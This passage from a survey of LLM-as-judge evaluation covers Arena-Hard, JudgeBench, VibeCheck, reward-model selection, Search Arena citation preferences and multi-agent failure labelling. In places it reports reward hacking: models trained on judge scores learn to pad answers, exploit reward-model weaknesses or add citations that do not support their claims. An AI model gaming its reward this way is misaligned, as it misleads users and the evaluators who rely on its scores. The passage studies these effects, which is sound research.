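Li and colleagues applied the same regression to the judge's verdicts in Arena-Hard, where the style weights capture any credit the judge gives for length and formatting. The limits that LMSYS gave for the human version apply here too. The data are observational, and some things, such as a worked solution to a reasoning problem, make an answer both longer and better, so style control may take away credit that the answer deserved.

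### The 2025 version

LMSYS wanted a benchmark that would change often, so that developers could not tune their models to it. Version 2.0 came out in spring 2025, a year after the first. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, it has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, with optional style control and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. A summary of code on GitHub from January 2026 gives OpenAI's o3-mini as the new baseline.

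A newer baseline was overdue because GPT-4-Turbo had already scored 82.6 against the old one in April 2024, and scores bunch together near 100 once several models win nearly every comparison. But the prompts, judge and baseline all changed at once, so scores from the two versions can't be compared.

### Correct answers instead of preferred ones

Every figure so far treats the Arena voters' choices as correct. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who include Stoica but not Gonzalez, argue in *JudgeBench* that this is doubtful for hard questions, because people in a hurry can't check a difficult proof or program and may pick the answer that is longer or sounds more plausible. Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether a judge can recognise the correct answer.

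The researchers took questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times. Where it got some attempts right and others wrong, they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which gave 350 pairs. Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge can't rely much on style or on a bias toward its own model family to choose between them.

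GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard judge prompt chose correctly on 56.57% of pairs, compared with 50.86% for a plain prompt. It did best in mathematics (75%) and worst on knowledge questions (51%). Tan and colleagues compare these results with 50% for random guessing, which somewhat understates the judge's performance. GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders, and a verdict that reversed counted as wrong, so guessing at random each time would score only 25%. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4o's accuracy on a single reading was 56.57% plus half the share of reversed verdicts, or between 57% and 78%.

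The pairs were also hard for GPT-4o by design, since they came from questions it could not answer reliably. When the researchers built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%.

A model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems. GPT-4o scored 56.57% as a judge and 54.57% as a solver, and Claude scored 64.29% and 64.57%. But the two could differ widely within a subject. The models did better as judges in mathematics, where GPT-4o scored 75% as a judge and 59% as a solver. They did worse as judges in coding. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but picked the working program in only 64% of pairs, so being able to write correct code evidently did not make it good at spotting subtle bugs in someone else's.

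Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better. In the paper's early-2025 revision, DeepSeek-R1 scored 73.14%, and o3-mini rose from 70.57% at its lowest reasoning setting to 80.86% at its highest, where it judged every coding pair correctly. Newer models have long since replaced these, so their scores are a poor guide to the best judges of late 2026.

A judge can be good at predicting which model voters will like and still be unreliable at checking a particular hard answer, so JudgeBench does not contradict Arena-Hard's 89.1%. Arena-Hard compares two models that differ in many ways over 500 prompts, and verdicts that reverse with the order of the answers largely cancel out. JudgeBench tests the judge on one pair of answers at a time, and the two differ only in correctness.

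### The dispute over training on Arena data

Arena-Hard became evidence in an argument about the Arena itself. Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models in the Arena, led the team behind *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The paper argued that large companies receive far more of the Arena's data than others and can train on it. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

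To measure how much Arena conversations help as training data, the researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with these conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. GPT-4o then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena conversations, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9% respectively, so the Arena conversations had not made the model more knowledgeable.

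In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the Arena team objected that Arena-Hard is a static benchmark of 500 items with an LLM judge and no human labels, and is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". The reply names no author, so there is no basis for attributing it to Gonzalez.

This defence is partly right, though awkward coming from the organisation behind Arena-Hard, which was promoted for how well it predicts the Arena. A year earlier LMSYS had described such a benchmark as "a forecast for true long-run performance", and *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites the 98.6% correlation as its reason for using Arena-Hard. But the correlation comes from models that mostly differ in overall ability, and it need not hold for three versions of one model that differ only in their training mix. Like the small LLaMA model that the MT-Bench team fine-tuned in 2023, these versions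 may have learned a style that the judge scores highly, which voters may or may not prefer.

The experiment also did not include a version trained on a similar amount of ordinary chat from another source, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to the Arena. Taken at face value, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be worth about 200 points on the Arena's scale. Collecting Arena votes on the three versions would have tested that directly.

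## What human preference measures, and where judges are used now (late 2024 to 2026)

Arena-Hard counted a judge as good if it reproduced the ranking from Chatbot Arena's voters. This standard doesn't explain why voters prefer one model to another or establish whether developers should try to satisfy those preferences. In late 2024, Gonzalez and his co-authors began to study the votes.

### VibeCheck: looking for the reasons behind votes

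Meta's Llama 3 posed a puzzle. In spring 2024 its 70-billion-parameter version ranked close to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus in the Arena, although both often beat it on traditional benchmarks. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built a tool to find out what users saw in it. Gonzalez is the paper's last author. A "vibe" here is any trait on which a reader can tell two texts apart, such as how formal or friendly they are. The tool works as follows:

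1. GPT-4o reads small batches of prompts with both models' answers and proposes traits that distinguish the models, describing the low and high end of each.
2. Two cheaper judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-70B, compare each pair of answers on each trait. A judge gives +1 if model A's answer is higher on the trait, -1 if it is lower and 0 if there is no clear difference. A verdict that changes with the order of the answers also counts as 0.
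3. The tool discards traits on which the two judges barely agree, and traits whose average score is close to zero, since these don't separate the models.
4. Logistic regression uses the remaining scores to guess which model wrote which answer and, separately, which answer the user voted for. GPT-4o then looks at the pairs whose authors the regression got wrong and proposes more traits, usually for three rounds.

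Step 3 measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The cut-off is low, at 0.2. Both raters are language models, so a trait can pass this test without being clear to people.

Dunlap and colleagues checked VibeCheck's traits against human observation by running it on GPT-3.5's and human experts' answers to the same questions. In an earlier study, 200 annotators had described how the two sets of answers differed. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, including GPT-3.5's formality and its longer answers. It missed two, one of which was that GPT-3.5 may make up facts. The researchers suspected that a weakness in GPT-4o, which had proposed the traits, was the cause.

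They then applied the tool to Arena votes between Llama 3 and its two rivals, and compared the traits it found with ten generic ones that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any answers.

| Prompts | Traits | Identifies the model | Predicts the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | VibeCheck | 80.3% | 59.3% |
| All | Generic list | 72.1% | 61.1% |
| Writing and chat | VibeCheck | 77.2% | 62.0% |
| Writing and chat | Generic list | 75.0% | 59.5% |
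| Science, maths and coding | VibeCheck | 68.7% | 57.3% |
| Science, maths and coding | Generic list | 65.9% | 58.4% |

VibeCheck is clearly better than the generic list at telling the models apart, but overall it predicts votes no better. The abstract gives its accuracy on votes as 61%, which matches the generic list's score in the results. Guessing would be right about half the time, so neither set of traits explains much about an individual vote.

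Voters tended to prefer answers with humour, bold or italic text and more formatting, and answers that said less about ethics. Llama 3 had all of these traits, which may explain part of its high rank. Preferences also depended on the task. *So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a dissertation whose committee Gonzalez chaired, reports that answers with humour and expressive emotion tended to win votes on writing prompts and lose them on technical ones, where logical rigour matters most.

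The paper's other experiments are weaker evidence about people, because language models supplied the preferences. In one, a panel of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared correct answers by GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B to the same maths problems, so GPT-4o was judging its own work. The panel preferred GPT-4o's answer in 76% of cases. The traits predicted the panel's choice 72.8% of the time, but if the test data had the same 76% split, always choosing GPT-4o would have been more accurate.

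Dunlap and colleagues warn that a trait may only correlate with the real reason for a vote, as with style control, and that rerunning the tool can produce different traits.

### When a model trains on the scores

A judge's biases matter more when developers use its scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores answers in place of human raters, and developers train a language model to get higher scores. If the reward model scores padded answers too highly, the language model learns to pad its answers.

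Developers usually choose a reward model by testing how well it matches human preferences. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues, including Gonzalez (2024), asked whether that match predicts the quality of the model trained with it. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each of 8,000 prompts, the Llama model wrote 16 answers. The answer the reward model ranked highest became the good example, and another drawn at random from its ranking became the bad one. The researchers then put the nine trained models in the Arena without revealing their names and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

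The best of them scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, which means it would win about 55% of comparisons that don't end in a tie. Four of the nine scored slightly below the original, within the margin of error, so training on those reward models had brought no visible benefit. A larger reward model didn't necessarily help, since the largest, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring result.

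Simple accuracy, meaning how often the reward model picked the same answer as an individual Arena voter, excluding ties, best predicted these results. How well the reward model reproduced the Arena's ranking of models had almost no predictive value. This weighs against choosing a reward model by the kind of ranking correlation highlighted in Arena-Hard's paper. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy works better because it is measured pair by pair. Mistakes that cancel out in a ranking can still do harm in this training method, because each one becomes a training example.

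By their figures, a group of LLM judges using the Arena-Hard prompt ranked 20 strong models almost exactly as voters did, with a Spearman correlation of 96.5%, but agreed with only 68.6% of individual votes. GPT-4's 87% agreement in the 2023 study came from an easier set of comparisons.

A reward model's score in its weakest category, such as coding or maths, also tended to predict the outcome better than its average score did. Frick and colleagues think the language model being trained exploits these weaknesses.

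The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 between its best measures and the Arena results, but it tested only nine reward models, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures on the same nine results, which makes the best ones look better than they would on new results. They used one base model and one training method, and say that other models and methods may need different things from a reward model.

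Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this is too coarse, because a reward model's errors vary in how they affect training and some do no harm.

Frick and colleagues also built a correctness test that pairs right answers with wrong ones, as JudgeBench does. A baseline that appears to score answers by length alone chose the right answer in 46% of pairs overall and 31% in coding. Rewarding length would therefore have been worse than guessing, even though Arena voters tend to like longer answers.

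### Citations that don't support the claim

Chatbots that search the web cite their sources, which should help readers check an answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), with Gonzalez again as last author, tested whether voters reward citations that do this. Between March and May 2025, the team ran a separate section of the Arena for such chatbots and collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,650 votes on 13 models.

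They added the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry model, using the same kind of regression as style control. Answers with more citations won more often. For a sample of 800 conversations, a language model then split each answer into claims, read the cited web pages and labelled each citation as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (regression weight 0.273) almost as much as supporting ones (0.285). If the regression measures differences in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation ahead on either count would beat an otherwise equal rival about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations came from pages on a related subject, so a voter would have to open and read those pages to see that they didn't support the claim.

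This is a correlation. The team did not test the effect of adding irrelevant citations to an otherwise unchanged answer, so something else about citation-heavy answers may explain the votes. Developers still have reason for caution, because a model trained on such votes could learn to add citations without making its claims easier to verify.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found a different pattern among experts. Gonzalez was not involved in this study. In it, 102 researchers made 12,249 comparisons between answers to scientific questions and could look at the sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider variety of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also marked down answers whose citations didn't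 match their reference lists.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety, and researchers assessing a literature summary may look more closely than a member of the public with a quick question. But together, their results rule out a single human preference about citations that a judge could learn once and apply everywhere.

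Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four downloadable models. On the smaller set, Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers by 6 to 11 points per standard deviation, while Skywork, which its developers trained specifically for judging, did not. But on the larger set, Skywork penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, far more than the experts did. None of the four penalised mismatched references as strongly as the experts did.

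The models did react when the researchers tampered with the references, but not always sensibly. Answers lost more points for wrong past dates than for future dates, which no real publication could have. They lost only 2 to 4 points when the researchers swapped the web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong page. Hou and colleagues conclude that scoring a judge only by its accuracy against human votes can hide such quirks.

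### Noisy votes and less safe answers

LLM judges and voters disagree partly because people also disagree about which answer is better. Miroyan and colleagues asked three experts to judge 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, and the experts agreed with the original voter in 68% of cases where neither declared a tie. The team does not treat the voter as wrong in the other 32%, since only the person who typed the prompt knows what they wanted. The best LLM judges in the reward-model study agreed with voters about as often. The prompts were different, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a judge that disagrees with almost a third of votes may be no worse than a human expert.

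In the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *Evaluation beyond benchmarks*, Dunlap (2026) called preference signals "far noisier and more style-dependent than they appear" and reported that Arena users "tend to prefer less safe responses". The VibeCheck results support a narrower claim, that voters preferred answers with less discussion of ethics and favored a model more willing to give controversial replies. This is narrower because an answer can be safe without a moral caveat. Still, both findings fit Gonzalez's 2023 remark that voters mark down models for declining to answer.

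Dunlap's dissertation also includes a benchmark for models that read images. It uses 500 prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. The benchmark scored 98.6% for agreement with the Arena's ranking of 16 models, on the measure designed for Arena-Hard. She and her co-authors stress that the benchmark measures human preference and does not explicitly test factual accuracy.

### Judges with narrower tasks

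Gonzalez and his co-authors also use language models to sort text into defined categories, which people can check more easily than an overall judgment of which answer is better. In Search Arena, GPT-4.1 labelled each prompt by what the user wanted, such as a fact, a recommendation or a piece of creative writing. On 150 prompts that people had also labelled, its agreement with their labels had a kappa of 0.81.

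Explaining why a system failed is harder. In a multi-agent system, several copies of a language model take on roles such as planner and programmer and work on a task together. The record of a single run, called a trace, can be long, and the error that caused the failure may come well before the end. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues, including Gonzalez, set out to find what goes wrong most often.

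For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, human experts studied 150 traces and listed 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the result. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces independently and reached a kappa of 0.88, which suggests that the definitions were clear. The team gave the labelling to an LLM judge only after these steps, and the conference version of the paper includes more than 1,600 annotated traces.

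According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a later paper that uses the same categories, the judge matched the experts' labels with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The gap between the two figures is worth a closer look. Kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.77 imply chance agreement of about 0.74. Most kinds of failure are presumably absent from most traces, so two raters who usually answered "no" would often agree even if they understood nothing. The judge did much better than chance, but the 94% figure makes the task look easier than it was.

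*Ask Your Advisor* also shows why a judge needs to be checked again for each new use. The paper studies systems in which one model can consult a stronger one, and its judge came from the same model family as the stronger model. The researchers therefore labelled 40 failed runs by hand, and they agreed with the judge on the main cause of failure in 35. Agreement ranged from 10 out of 10 for two set-ups to 7 out of 10 for another, but groups of ten are too small to show that the difference is real.

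Other studies found less reliable labels. In *MAESTRO* (2026), two judges labelled the same failed run, in which the system replied that its tools could not find the answer. One classed this as an empty answer and the other as a factual error. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) asked models to label whole debates between agents. The models could sometimes recognise a broad type of failure, but struggled to say which turn had caused it or whether a later reply had corrected it. Cemri and colleagues may have got a better result partly because of the work people put into the definitions beforehand.

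### What companies rely on

Outside research, people still did most of the evaluation in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Gonzalez co-authored, draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools. Of 306 survey responses, 86 concerned agents already in use or on trial with real users. Of these, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, with methods such as LLM judges as an additional check. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams used no formal benchmark and depended on expert feedback or on trying out two versions with users.

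This partly reflects how companies use agents. More than 90% of the systems in the survey served people directly, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, so someone was often there to notice a mistake. The researchers recruited mainly through Berkeley events and their own professional networks, and they caution against treating the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry. In their own analysis, a language model suggested categories for the survey's one free-text question, but three people assigned the labels, and people did all the initial coding of the interviews.

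The interviews in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) suggest that practitioners rely on people partly out of necessity. They wanted automatic evaluation they could run at scale, but still depended on their own intuition, user feedback and experts. One practitioner found a model's evaluation most useful when it pointed to examples of weaknesses in an answer instead of giving a score.

A judge can also work alongside a human reviewer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared three ways of deciding whether a business agent had completed its task, using separately reviewed human labels as the standard.

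| Reviewer | Accuracy | Completed tasks recognised | Correct when saying "completed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 75.6% | 53.8% | 66.7% |
| Person alone | 67.9% | 73.1% | 51.3% |
| Both together | 82.1% | 76.9% | 71.4% |

The judge was right more often than the person overall but missed nearly half of the completed tasks. The person recognised more of those but also marked more failed tasks as completed. Together they did better than either alone on all three measures. The paper reports no test of statistical significance, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 78 cases, in which the pair would have been right on five more cases than the judge alone.
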